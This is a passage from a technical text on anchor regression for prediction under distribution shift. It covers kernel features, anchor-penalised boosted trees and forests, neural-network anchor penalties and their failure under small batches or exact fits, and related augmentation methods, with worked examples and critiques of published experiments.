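The guarantee fails as a result, even with a rich projection. In the quadratic counterexample, Y = X² + ε_Y and the rule is 0.9x² + 0.2. With anchor features a and a² − 1, the anchor loss excluding outcome noise is 0.06 + 0.02γ. The feature-space shift set includes A = 3 once γ reaches 3²/1 + 8²/2 = 41, where the loss is 0.88, but the actual error at A = 3 is 1.02. The larger penalty more than accounts for the change in the mean residual, but the loss still uses the training average of the residual variance, 0.06, whereas the variance at A = 3 is 0.38.

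With a Gaussian kernel, a change in the anchor cannot shift the features by a fixed nonzero vector unless the anchor completely determines the input. The features of distinct inputs are linearly independent, so adding the same nonzero vector to the features of two different inputs cannot produce the features of an input in both cases. Shi and Xu use this kernel, so their structural model, in which the noise is independent of the anchors, cannot hold except in trivial cases. Their identification argument still holds because it requires only zero correlation, but a worst-case guarantee does not.

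Some hand-picked features do satisfy the condition. If a laboratory's instrument reads 10% too high, every log measurement shifts by the same amount, so a model that is linear in the logs keeps the full guarantee. The worst-case result of Berarducci and colleagues, which does not require additive shifts, also allows spline features. Its bound on second moments then applies to the features, so if x² is one of them, the bound limits the fourth moment of X.

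### When kernels are a sensible choice

Kernels suit datasets of a few hundred to a few thousand observations where the outcome varies smoothly with the inputs. The method is simpler with discrete anchors, because the projection only averages the features and outcomes within each hospital. *Kernel Minimum Distance Estimation and Testing with Conditional Moment Restrictions* recommends matching the kernel to the type of anchor, including mixtures of discrete and continuous variables. With continuous anchors, Zhang and colleagues' moment penalty avoids the projection stage.

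A linear kernel is also worth adding to the Gaussian one. In Bühlmann's model with Gaussian variables, the best robust predictor is the true function plus a linear adjustment. The Gaussian kernel alone fits a sum of local bumps, which represents that adjustment poorly outside the training data.

The main computational burden is the kernel matrix, which has n² entries, and solving the equations takes time proportional to n³. In double precision, one matrix takes 0.8 gigabytes at 10,000 observations and 8 terabytes at a million. Londschien and colleagues fit 1,000 boosted trees with an anchor loss to a million observations in 30 to 60 seconds on a 32-core machine. For larger datasets, the analyst can replace the kernel with a few hundred explicit features, such as splines or a random approximation to the Gaussian kernel, then multiply the feature matrix and the outcomes by W and run ridge regression.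 When the anchors are hospital labels, the time this takes grows only linearly with n.

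## Fitting boosted trees and forests with an anchor loss

Tree ensembles are often used for large tables such as hospital records because they fit quickly and handle interactions between inputs. A regression tree divides the input space into rectangular regions, called leaves, and predicts one number in each. A random forest averages many trees grown on random resamples of the data.

Gradient boosting instead adds trees one at a time. Starting from a constant prediction, it computes the negative gradient of the loss, which shows how each observation's prediction should change to lower the loss fastest. It fits a small tree to these values and adds a fraction of its output, often 0.1, to the current prediction. For squared error, the negative gradient is the residual, so each tree fits what the earlier trees left unexplained. The algorithm uses the loss only through its derivatives, so it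 needs few changes for an anchor loss.

### Bühlmann's anchor boosting

For the anchor loss ‖W(Y − f)‖²/(2n), the negative gradient is the pseudo-response

W²(Y − f)/n, where W² = I + (γ − 1)Π_A

With hospitals as anchors, and leaving out the factor 1/n, a patient with residual r in a hospital with mean residual μ has the pseudo-response r + (γ − 1)μ. At γ = 7, a patient with residual 1 in a hospital with mean residual 2 gets 1 + 6 × 2 = 13. Bühlmann starts from f = 0 and repeats two steps:

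1. Fit a regression method, the base learner, to the pseudo-response, using only the inputs.
2. Add ν times the fitted function to f, with ν = 0.1 by default.

The base learner can be any regression method with standard software. Bühlmann used a whole random forest at each step, and also a linear model followed by a forest fitted to its residuals.

The simplest stopping rule picks the iteration with the lowest anchor loss on the training data, and a variant continues until the loss is 10% above that minimum. This can work because a large γ can make the steps overshoot, so that the training loss rises again. In ordinary boosting the training loss usually keeps falling, and the rule would be useless. For other base learners, Bühlmann suggests a lower limit on the training loss. He fits a well-tuned model that predicts WY from the inputs and the anchors together. No function of the inputs alone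 should have a lower anchor loss than this model's squared error, so a lower training loss indicates overfitting.

### Bühlmann's simulations

The main simulation has two anchors, one hidden confounder and ten inputs:

X_j = A₁ + A₂ + 2H + ε_j, Y = f₀(X₂, X₃) − 2A₁ + 3H + ε_Y

The anchors and the confounder are standard normal, and the noise terms have standard deviations 0.5 and 0.25. The true function f₀ is either a sum of two step functions, or the same sum plus X₂ + X₃. Bühlmann fixed γ at 7 without tuning, trained on 300 observations and tested on 2,000, and repeated this 100 times. The anchors have mean 1 and variance 5 under the moderate shift, and mean 10 and variance 2 under the strong shift. The table gives the reduction in the median absolute error relative to the plain base learner, using the stopping rule that allows a 10% overshoot.

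| True function | Shift | Forest | Linear model plus forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Moderate | 23.2% | 23.5% |
| Steps | Strong | 28.6% | 65.6% |
| Steps plus linear | Moderate | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| Steps plus linear | Strong | −100.8% | 83.3% |

The plain base learner is a single fit without boosting, so these figures combine the effects of boosting and of the penalty. The 83.3% in the last row also depends on a poor baseline. Bühlmann reports that in this setting, anchor boosting with the combined learner had a median error 15.2% below that of a plain forest. From this and the last row one can work out roughly how all four methods compare, with the plain forest's error set to 1:

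| Method | Median error | 80th percentile | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchor boosting, forest | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Plain linear model plus forest | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Anchor boosting, linear model plus forest | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Adding a linear model without the penalty made the median error five times as large. Most of the 83.3% improvement reverses that increase, and the improvement over an ordinary forest is much smaller.

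Bühlmann says the forest fails because it cannot capture the linear part of f₀ under strong shifts. A rough calculation shows how this doubles the error. The ten inputs are nearly copies of S = A₁ + A₂ + 2H, with an average correlation of 0.97. For Gaussian variables, the best fit is the true function plus a linear adjustment, which here is +0.67S for ordinary regression and −0.44S with the penalty at γ = 7. For positive S, the fitted outcome is therefore about 2.67S without the penalty and 1.56S with it.

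In training, S rarely exceeds 6, but under the strong shift both S and the outcome average 20. A forest predicts a constant outside the training range, so its prediction at S = 20 is roughly the one it makes near the upper end of that range, say at S = 5.5. This prediction is about 15 without the penalty and 9 with it. The plain forest comes closer to 20 because its slope is too steep, which partly offsets the error from levelling off too early. The penalty corrects only the slope, so the total error is larger.

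The linear part of the combined learner keeps rising outside the training range. By the same rough calculation, it predicts about 49 without the penalty and 26 with it, so a better slope helps here. When f₀ contains only steps, the average outcome under the strong shift is −20. The penalty moves the forest's prediction from about 4 to −2, which is closer to that average but leaves most of the error.

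In a third system, the anchors affect each input with different random coefficients, so the inputs are less alike. Under the strong shift, the median error fell by 9.6% with the forest and 28.5% with the combined learner, but the largest error fell by only 6.3% and 1.5%. Bühlmann also ranked the inputs by how much the error grew after randomly permuting each one. X₂ and X₃, the only inputs in f₀, ranked higher under anchor boosting with the combined learner than under a standard forest's importance measure.

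In all three systems, the anchors act linearly, and the anchors, confounder and noise are Gaussian. These conditions suit the linear projection in the loss, so the simulations are a favourable test of the method.

### Exact leaf values

Londschien and colleagues developed a faster algorithm for large datasets, which also handles yes-or-no outcomes. Write the loss as

½‖y − f‖² + ½(γ − 1)‖P_A(y − f)‖²

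where P_A is the projection matrix Π_A. Its gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) are

g = −(y − f) − (γ − 1)P_A(y − f)

H = I + (γ − 1)P_A

The algorithm starts from the average outcome and fits a tree to −g, as before. It then keeps the tree's splits but replaces its leaf values. Let M be the matrix with one row per observation and one column per leaf, containing a 1 where the observation falls in the leaf. The new leaf values are

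β = −(MᵀHM)⁻¹Mᵀg

Because the loss is quadratic, these values are the best for the given splits. The algorithm adds 0.1 times the tree to the prediction and continues.

An ordinary tree fitted to −g would use the average of −g in each leaf. This ignores the loss's curvature (its Hessian), which is γ times as large in the directions that the anchors explain as in the others.

### One leaf update by hand

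Take two hospitals with four patients each, γ = 4, and a tree with a single split. The current residuals are:

| | Left leaf | Right leaf | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hospital 2 | −2 | −1, −2, −3 | −2 |

Each value of −g is the residual plus three times the hospital's mean residual. In the left leaf the values are 7, 8, 9 and −8, which add up to 16. In the right leaf they add up to −16.

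The diagonal entry of MᵀHM for the left leaf is its number of patients plus a penalty term, 4 + 3 × (3²/4 + 1²/4) = 11.5. The right leaf has the same entry by symmetry. The off-diagonal entry is 3 × (3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4) = 4.5. It is not zero because both leaves contain patients from the same hospitals, so changing one leaf's value affects how much the other should change. The equations are

11.5 β_L + 4.5 β_R = 16

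4.5 β_L + 11.5 β_R = −16

and their solution is β_L = 16/7 ≈ 2.29 and β_R = −2.29. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predictions in the two leaves move by 0.229 up and down. The next table compares full steps of different sizes, using the sum of squared residuals plus three times the part explained by the hospitals.

| Left leaf value (right leaf is its negative) | Mean residual in hospital 1 | Anchor loss |
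|---|---|---|
| 0 (no update) | 2 | 132 |
| 1 (mean residual in the leaf) | 1.5 | 82 |
| 2.29 (exact update) | 0.86 | 58.9 |
| 4 (mean of −g in the leaf) | 0 | 100 |

For general γ, the exact value in this example is 4γ/(3 + γ), and the mean of −g is γ. As γ grows, the exact value approaches 4, the value that makes both hospitals' mean residuals zero, while the mean of −g grows without limit. If boosting kept choosing this split with γ = 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, steps based on the mean would jump back and forth across the solution, each about 1.6 times as long as the one before.

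Londschien and colleagues' first implementation lacked the exact update, so they had to tune the learning rate for each γ and use more trees. For γ ≥ 50, the algorithm diverged even at learning rates of 0.001 and below. For squared error, steps based on leaf means lower the loss whenever the learning rate is below 2/γ, which is 0.04 at γ = 50. The divergence at 0.001 therefore probably arose with binary outcomes, where the curvature of the loss has no such upper limit. With the exact update, a learning rate of 0.1 works without tuning.

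For squared error, the exact update also never increases the training loss. Bühlmann's rule of stopping at the lowest training loss therefore no longer works, and the analyst has to fix the number of trees or choose it on held-out data.

For binary outcomes, Londschien and colleagues apply the same formula to the probit anchor loss. Because this loss is not quadratic, the update is a single Newton step towards the best leaf values and may not reach them.

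Exact leaf values can also lie outside the range of the data. In the example, the exact value exceeds 3, the largest residual of any patient, once γ is above 9. Londschien and colleagues regard the constant predictions of trees beyond the training range as a conservative response to shifts, because they stay among the observed outcomes. This holds for ordinary trees, whose leaf values are averages, but the constant predicted by an anchor-boosted tree may be larger than any outcome in the data.

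### Running time and settings

The extra computation per tree is small. With hospitals as anchors, MᵀHM depends only on how many patients each hospital has in each leaf, and a tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves. The implementation builds on the boosting library LightGBM and takes 30 to 60 seconds for a million observations with 100 inputs and six environments.

In their intensive-care study, Londschien and colleagues used 1,000 trees of depth at most 3 and kept most of LightGBM's other default settings. They recommend limiting the depth because LightGBM's way of growing trees otherwise gives highly variable fits. Using 500 or 2,000 trees barely changed how accuracy depended on γ, which suggests that the penalty acts mainly in the early iterations. This is plausible because once the mean residual in every hospital is close to zero, the negative gradient −g is almost the ordinary residual,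 so the later trees are fitted much as in ordinary boosting.

Londschien and colleagues also adapt the fitted trees when some outcomes from the new hospital are available. They keep every split and re-estimate the leaf values on the new data without the anchor penalty, then average the old and new values using a weight chosen by cross-validation. Leaves that contain no new patients keep their old values. This needs far less data than learning new splits.

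### Choosing splits by the anchor loss: AnchorForest

The exact update corrects the leaf values but not the choice of splits, which still comes from an ordinary tree fitted to −g. In the worked example, the split reduces that tree's squared error by 128 but the anchor loss by only 73. The ratio is (3 + γ)/4, so at γ = 50 the ordinary criterion overstates the gain by a factor of about 13. The two criteria agree for a split that puts equal numbers from both hospitals in each leaf. Large γ therefore biases the trees towards inputs that distinguish the hospitals, which help to equalise the mean residuals in training but may be of little use for predicting outcomes at a new hospital.

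AnchorForest, part of the R package presented in *Spectrally Deconfounded Models* (Ulmer and Scheidegger, 2025), scores each split by the anchor loss. Its tree algorithm comes from *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (Ulmer, Scheidegger and Bühlmann, 2025), a method designed for hidden confounders that affect many inputs. That method multiplies the residuals by a matrix Q that shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, because those directions contain most of the confounding. AnchorForest replaces Q with the anchor matrix W.

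In an ordinary regression tree, the best value for a leaf is the average outcome there, so the algorithm can treat each leaf separately. After multiplication by W, every leaf value depends on all observations. If P is the matrix that records which observation is in which leaf, the leaf values are the coefficients from regressing WY on WP. The tree grows as follows:

1. For each candidate split, let e be the vector with a 1 for every observation that would move to the new leaf.
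2. Remove from We the part that the columns of WP already explain, and scale the remainder to length one. Call the result u.
3. The split would reduce the anchor loss by (uᵀWY)². Choose the split with the largest reduction.
4. Re-estimate all leaf values by regression.

Splitting one leaf also changes the gains from splitting the others. Recomputing them all would be slow, so by default the algorithm computes gains only for the two new leaves and reuses the old values elsewhere. Ulmer and colleagues argue that the error is small enough for the chosen splits to remain reasonable. The forest averages trees grown on random resamples, and by default each split considers a random half of the inputs.

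Most of the running time goes to scoring candidate splits. An ordinary tree algorithm goes through the sorted values of an input and updates a running sum, so scoring each candidate takes almost no time. The published algorithm instead multiplies an n × n matrix by e for every candidate. With 10,000 observations, 100 inputs and the package's default limit of 100 split points per input, the first split of each tree has up to 5,000 candidates, and each needs up to 100 million operations. Londschien and colleagues considered this too slow for their data, because the running time grows much faster than the number of observations.

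For hospital labels, the full matrix is unnecessary because the products in the score depend only on the number of patients and the sum of outcomes for each combination of hospital and leaf. A specialised implementation could therefore be much faster. The current implementation of AnchorForest suits datasets of a few thousand observations, where better splits may be worth the extra time.

The package's default penalty strength is 7 for a forest but 0.5 for a single tree, and values below 1 give differences between hospitals less weight than ordinary least squares does. The correction for hidden confounding is also on by default, so fitting only the anchor loss requires turning it off. The package can also grow trees with one environment left out at a time, then report each observation's error using only trees that had no data from its environment. This estimate is closer to the error in a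 new hospital than the usual one for forests.

### Reweighting for rare shifts

CVaR anchor regression, which protects against rare, large shifts, needs only one more step. Before each new tree, the algorithm of Londschien recomputes the weights qₑ that put as much weight as allowed on the environments with the largest squared mean residuals. With r an observation's residual, μₑ the mean residual in its environment and wₑ that environment's share of the data, the negative gradient becomes

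r − μₑ + γ(qₑ/wₑ)μₑ

At α = 1 this is the pseudo-response of ordinary anchor boosting. For smaller α, environments in the tail have an effective penalty of up to γ/α, and those outside it have a penalty of zero. With γ = 5 and α = 0.1, the effective penalty can reach 50. Londschien and colleagues could not fit their model at that level without the exact leaf update.

Londschien fitted this version to about six million New York taxi trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments, and tested it on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. As with the linear version, lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while the overall error stayed similar.

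### No guarantee at finite γ

None of these methods has a worst-case guarantee at finite γ. Londschien and colleagues acknowledge this and cite only Bühlmann's result on constant mean residuals at γ = ∞. They rely on the intuition from the linear case that similar residuals across hospitals make a model more robust, and on their intensive-care experiments, where the penalty improved accuracy in some of the new hospitals. The CVaR theorem does not cover boosted trees either, and Londschien says they would need a separate analysis. Ulmer and colleagues prove a result about removing hidden confounding as the numbers of inputs and observations grow, but that result is for the matrix Q and does not carry over to W.

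Fixing the splits makes a tree's prediction linear in the leaf indicators. But as with kernel features, the linear theorem still does not apply, because a real shift moves patients between leaves, which is generally not an additive shift of the indicators.

For boosted trees and forests, γ therefore only sets how heavily the fit penalises differences between the training hospitals. An analyst cannot derive γ from the size of the expected shift, so has to choose it by testing on environments left out of training.

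## Adding an anchor penalty to a neural network

A neural network can minimise the anchor loss directly, because gradient training works with any differentiable function of the residuals. But a network usually trains on small batches of observations and is often flexible enough to fit its training data exactly. Either small batches or an exact fit can make the anchor penalty ineffective while the training loss looks normal.

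### The loss and one training step

Let f be the network's prediction and r = Y − f(X) the residual. With environment labels as anchors, the nonlinear objective of Bühlmann is

Σₑ wₑ [ Eₑ(r²) + (γ − 1) μₑ² ]

where wₑ is the share of the data from environment e, Eₑ(r²) its mean squared residual and μₑ its mean residual. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of observations and compute their residuals.
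2. Average the residuals within each environment to estimate μₑ.
3. Insert these averages into the loss.
4. Compute the gradient with respect to the network's weights by backpropagation, and move the weights a small distance against it.

The gradient pushes each prediction in proportion to r + (γ − 1)μₑ, which is also the pseudo-response in anchor boosting. At γ = 7, a patient with residual r = −0.2 in a hospital with mean residual μₑ = 0.5 has a pseudo-response of −0.2 + 6 × 0.5 = 2.8. The step raises this patient's prediction, even though it is already too high, because the hospital's predictions are too low on average.

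For a continuous anchor such as age, step 2 becomes a regression of the residuals on the anchor. *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions* (2022) replaces the linear projection with the conditional mean E[r | A], which also captures nonlinear dependence.

### How the penalty differs from IRM and V-REx

Two better-known penalties for neural networks also compare environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the inputs on which the same final layer is optimal in every environment. Its usual approximation, IRMv1, penalizes the squared derivative of each environment's risk with respect to a scalar multiplying the predictions. For squared error this is 4(Eₑ[r f(X)])², which is large when rescaling the predictions would improve them in that environment. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalizes the variance of the risks Eₑ(r²) across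 environments.

Suppose a model's predictions are on average 1 too high in one hospital and 1 too low in another, with equal scatter. The two hospitals have equal risk, so V-REx adds no penalty, but the anchor penalty is positive. If the predictions are right on average in both hospitals but outcomes are noisier in one, V-REx adds a penalty and the anchor penalty is zero.

### Small batches weaken the penalty

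As in linear anchor regression, the squared mean of n residuals from an environment overestimates the square of the true mean residual by σₑ²/n on average, where σₑ² is the residual variance in that environment. With four observations and unit variance, this adds 0.25 on average, even if the true mean residual is zero. Here n is the number of the hospital's patients in the batch, rather than in the whole dataset as in the linear case, so collecting more data doesn't reduce the bias.

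If every environment contributes n observations to each batch, the expected loss is proportional to an anchor loss with a smaller penalty strength:

γ_eff = γn / (n + γ − 1)

| Observations per environment in a batch | Effective γ when γ = 7 | Effective γ when γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 32 | 5.9 | 19.8 |
| 256 | 6.8 | 42.0 |

With one observation per environment, the mean residual is the residual itself. The loss is then γ times the ordinary squared error, so training reduces to ordinary least squares for any γ. This can easily happen by accident. For example, a random batch of 256 taxi trips from 261 pickup zones has about one trip per zone.

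One of three remedies Londschien discusses is to draw the same number of observations from every environment, so that none has only one or two in a batch, and restore the true proportions through the weights wₑ. But for a fixed batch size, more observations per environment means fewer environments. This is a problem for the CVaR version of the penalty, which has to find the worst environments in each batch.

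Another remedy is to subtract an estimate of the bias. If s² is the variance of the n residuals, computed with divisor n, the corrected square is μ̂ₑ² − s²/(n − 1). This equals the average product of residuals over all pairs of different observations, so no residual is multiplied by itself and the noise averages out. The corrected square can be negative. For example, residuals of 1, −1, 1 and −1 give −1/3, and with γ = 7 the loss for that environment is 1 − 6/3 = −1. Moving these residuals further apart would lower the loss more. Such effects cancel over many batches, but they make training noisier when γ exceeds n.

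The correction also removes little of the bias in a tail average. Suppose no zone has a shift, all residuals have unit variance, and there are 261 zones with 32 observations each. The average of the largest tenth of the squared means is about 4.4/32 = 0.14. Correcting each square lowers this to about 0.11, but the true value is zero. Most of the bias remains because the tail average includes only the zones whose means happen to be furthest from zero.

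The third remedy is to keep a running average of each environment's mean residual across training steps. If each new batch gets a weight of 0.1, the average is about as noisy as the mean of a batch 19 times as large. But the average includes residuals from earlier versions of the network, so it lags behind the current mean residual when the network's parameters change quickly.

### The taxi experiment

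Londschien used equal draws and bias correction in a network version of CVaR anchor regression, which in the linear case protects against rare, large shifts. Using the same New York taxi data as for the boosted version, he trained the network on July 2019 trips from 261 pickup zones and tested it on 202,790 April 2020 trips from 235 zones. The network predicted the logarithm of the total fare from inputs that included distance, duration, pickup hour, weekday and payment type.

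The network had three hidden layers of 64 units with ReLU activations. Londschien set aside about 10% of the July trips in each zone for validation, which left 5,430,013 for training. Each batch had 32 trips from each zone, 8,352 in total, and an epoch had 651 batches. Londschien trained the network on ordinary squared error for five epochs, then on the CVaR anchor loss for another 25. The warm-up probably helps because the mean residuals of an untrained network are large and would dominate the loss. Londschien kept the version with the lowest average validation error in the worst tenth of zones.

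The tail average needs one more device. For squared mean residuals Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = min over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/α }

so one can train the cutoff t together with the weights. Only zones above the cutoff contribute to the penalty's gradient. Londschien replaced the kink at Z = t with a smooth curve so that zones near the cutoff also contribute.

The network's results are medians of three runs. As with the linear and boosted models, lowering α and γ together reduced the network's average error in the worst tenth of zones while its mean error stayed similar. In all three models, among fits with similar mean error, those with smaller α also had lower error at every quantile within the worst fifth of zones.

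This is evidence that a network can be trained with the CVaR penalty. However, the April zones were also in the training data, so the test measures robustness to a change over time and not to new places. Londschien matched the fits by their April error, which an analyst wouldn't know when choosing α and γ. The checkpoint rule also uses total error, so a zone can influence which checkpoint is chosen just because its fares are hard to predict, which the CVaR anchor penalty is designed to avoid. As with boosted trees, the shift guarantee would need a separate analysis.

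### When the network fits its training data exactly

The taxi network has about 10,000 weights and millions of training trips, so it cannot memorise them. But many networks have more weights than observations and can reach a training error of zero. Every residual is then zero, so each environment's mean residual is zero and the penalty is zero for any γ. If the environments are hospitals, the mean residuals of new patients may still differ widely between them.

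The penalty also becomes small before the network fits the training data exactly. The squared mean residuals can't exceed the mean squared error, so for γ ≥ 1 the anchor loss lies between the ordinary loss and γ times the ordinary loss. When the ordinary training loss is 0.001, the anchor loss is at most 0.1 even with γ = 100.

In linear regression with more input variables than observations, γ does not affect which of the many exact fits gradient descent finds when it starts from zero coefficients. Every step adds a linear combination of the training input vectors. If these vectors are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all outcomes exactly, so training converges to the same coefficients for every γ > 0. Very wide networks can behave almost like models that are linear in their weights during training, and γ should then have little effect on them either.

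The experimental evidence comes from related penalties. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) studied linear classifiers with two environments. The inputs contain a core signal, whose relation to the class is stable, and a spurious signal, whose relation varies between environments. In their simulation, 800 observations from one environment contained the spurious signal and 100 from the other did not. They trained with IRMv1, V-REx, group DRO and two methods that match feature distributions across environments. With few inputs, these methods were much more accurate than ordinary training in the worst environment. As the number of inputs grew, they all began to fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage. IRMv1 became almost identical to ordinary training.

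Wald and colleagues also proved that the problem extends beyond these penalties. For suitable signal strengths and enough inputs, any method that separates the training classes with a given margin has a worst-case error of at least one half, with probability at least 99%. A classifier that separates the classes using only the core signal exists, but no method can reliably find it from the data.

This is because, with very many inputs, a useful classifier is essentially a weighted sum of the training observations, which are nearly at right angles to one another. To classify an observation correctly by a clear margin, the sum must therefore give that observation weight. In the simulation, only the larger environment contains the spurious signal, so avoiding it would require the weights there to cancel out, which is impossible if every observation needs a positive weight.

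Yoshida and Slavakis proved a simpler bound for IRMv1 in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025). If the training risks add up to at most δ, the penalty in every environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. A small training loss therefore guarantees a small penalty, even for a model that relies on spurious features.

Neither paper tested the anchor penalty, and the theorem of Wald and colleagues is about classification. The algebra above is still enough to show that the penalty has no effect on an exact fit.

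Even when a flexible model doesn't fit the training data exactly, a penalty computed on that data may fail to constrain the model elsewhere. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear predictor that nearly matches the best invariant predictor on the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained model after a shift.

### Keeping the penalty active

Wald and colleagues split the data and use one half to fit a separate classifier to each environment. They then use the other half to combine the two outputs under the invariance constraint. This second stage has only two weights, so it cannot memorise the held-out data. They prove that this gives a low worst-case error under their model when the signals are strong enough for the sample size.

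Another test of the idea used images of birds against land or water backgrounds, with a penalty on the difference in false-negative rates between backgrounds. With a single-stage fit, the penalty stopped working once there were enough features to fit the training data. With a two-stage fit, the penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

The same approach suits anchor regression. One trains the network on some of the patients, then uses it only as an encoder, with a few of its outputs serving as inputs to linear anchor regression on the other patients. The held-out residuals are not zero, so γ matters again.

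Yoshida and Slavakis instead change the penalty by squaring the gradient for each observation before averaging. They then give extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty, which can make the other weights negative. In their experiments on simulated data and four image datasets, this method beat other versions of IRM. The same squaring doesn't work for the anchor penalty, because squaring each residual before averaging gives the ordinary squared error. For squared error, their penalty is also zero when the model fits the data exactly.

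A simpler option is to stop training early or use stronger weight decay, so that the network never fits the data exactly. To check whether the penalty still works, one can compute the mean residual for held-out patients at each training hospital. If these means are large while the training means are near zero, the network is fitting individual patients and the penalty no longer controls differences between hospitals.

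### Anchor data augmentation

The transformation used in linear anchor regression moves data points off the original curve, so a network cannot simply train on the transformed data. *Anchor Data Augmentation* (Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz, 2023) rescales the transformation to keep the points close to the curve, then trains the network on them.

The method, ADA, needs no recorded anchors. It groups the observations with k-means clustering and uses the cluster labels as anchors. For each batch it draws γ uniformly between 1/α and α, where α > 1 is a tuning parameter unrelated to the tail fraction in CVaR. It then replaces each observation in a cluster with means x̄ and ȳ by

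x̃ = x̄ + (x − x̄)/√γ, ỹ = ȳ + (y − ȳ)/√γ

This is the anchor transformation divided by √γ. It moves points towards the cluster centre when γ is above 1 and away from it when γ is below 1.

Suppose Y = X² and a cluster contains the points (1, 1) and (3, 9), so its centre is (2, 5). With γ = 4, the original anchor transformation moves the first point to (3, 6), which is 3 below the curve. ADA moves it to (1.5, 3), which is 0.75 above the curve. In a narrower cluster, with inputs 1.9 and 2.1, ADA's error is only about 0.01. Schneider and colleagues justify ADA's transformation with a first-order Taylor expansion, which is accurate when the clusters are small.

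"Anchor Data Augmentation" states that its method, ADA, "inherits the generalization properties" of anchor regression, but the shift guarantee does not carry over. ADA uses cluster labels as anchors, and these are not valid anchors because they are computed from the data and so are influenced by the system. Differences between clusters also need not resemble differences between hospitals or years. Even true anchors would not provide a finite-radius guarantee for a neural network.

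Drawing γ from a range around 1 also makes the penalty weak, even if the range is wide. In a linear model, ADA with full-sample cluster means is equivalent to anchor regression with an effective γ of 1/E[1/γ], which is 1.08 for α = 2 and 2.15 for α = 10. In their linear experiments, Schneider and colleagues instead used a fixed grid of values and their reciprocals. For α = 10 and ten augmentations, this grid gives an effective γ of about 0.3, which penalizes differences between clusters less than least squares does. Any gains there must come from the extra training points rather than protection against shifts.

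The main comparison is with C-Mixup, which creates new training points by averaging pairs of observations with similar outcomes. The table shows results from five of the tests, each averaged over three runs. The first test uses data from the training distribution, and the other four use data from a shifted distribution.

| Test | Ordinary training | C-Mixup, rerun | C-Mixup, originally published | ADA |
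|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise, error | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.72 | 2.36 |
| Recoloured clothing images, error | 0.164 | 0.158 | 0.146 | 0.175 |
| Crime rates, error in worst state | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.146 | 0.156 |
| Video-game skill, error in worst league | 7.91 | 8.22 | 7.36 | 6.88 |
| Drug binding, correlation in worst year (higher is better) | 0.439 | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.448 |

ADA beat the rerun of C-Mixup in four of these tests but beat the published C-Mixup results in only two. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge they could not fully reproduce the published results. They also tuned the training settings for ADA while using the published settings for C-Mixup, which favours ADA. On the clothing images, ADA did worse than ordinary training. ADA is a reasonable way to augment a small dataset, but it doesn't replace recorded anchors.

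### Synthetic environments

Yang and colleagues also use no anchors. Their penalty measures how much the squared error varies with the prediction, and their worst-case theorem covers only shifts that reweight observations according to predicted values. For other shifts, the method relies on finding a function close to the causal function g₀. If Y = g₀(X) + ε and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X), then g₀ has the same expected squared error at every predicted value, so its penalty is zero.

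Yang and colleagues tested this with a small network with eight hidden units per layer, trained on 2,000 observations. Its two inputs were the sum and difference of two variables, one a cause of the outcome and the other an effect of it. At test time, they changed how the effect depended on the outcome. The table gives the mean squared error over 50 repetitions, where λ is the penalty weight.

| λ | No shift | Sign of effect reversed | Noise in effect tripled | Sign reversed and effect doubled |
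|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.50 | 3.06 | 2.41 | 5.01 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 2.39 | 1.19 | 4.08 |
| 500 | 1.07 | 1.95 | 1.24 | 3.01 |
| 5,000 | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.58 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 | 1.67 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 2.64 |
| Causal function | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty more than halved the largest error, but no tested value of λ brought the network close to the causal function g₀ in all four settings. The network was closest to g₀ at λ = 100 and 500, while the worst-case error was smallest at λ = 5,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that a large λ favors fits that reduce the penalty by chance in the training sample. They have no rule for choosing λ from data.

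The comparison with anchor regression used linear rules. A recorded anchor weakly shifted a variable caused by the outcome, and the test shifts again changed how that variable was generated. The worst-case error was 13.85 for least squares, 12.68 for DRIG, 6.56 for anchor regression and 4.22 for the synthetic-environment penalty, compared with 4.01 for the causal rule. Computing the synthetic-environment penalty separately at each anchor value lowered the error from 4.22 to 4.11.

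Several features of this test favour the new penalty. The test shifts change the coefficients of the system, which anchor regression's guarantees do not cover. The largest γ tried was 100, at which anchor regression's coefficients, computed with exact expectations, are 0.31 from the causal ones. At γ = 1,000 the distance falls to 0.04, although with 2,000 observations sampling noise would cancel part of this gain. The noise also had two peaks, which the penalty requires. If the inputs and outcome are jointly Gaussian, the least-squares residual is independent of the inputs, so the penalty is zero at the least-squares solution and the method returns least squares for every λ. In the Gaussian worked example from the linear theory, anchor regression therefore provides protection that synthetic environments do not.

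The single-cell gene data give a more realistic comparison, also with linear rules. Yang and colleagues varied the number of intervention environments in training and measured the worst-case error on 50 unseen interventions:

| Training interventions | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG plus synthetic environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
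| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Synthetic environments helped most when there were few real ones, but with ten interventions, DRIG alone did better. Yang and colleagues chose every method's settings using the test errors, so the gains would probably be smaller for an analyst without test outcomes.

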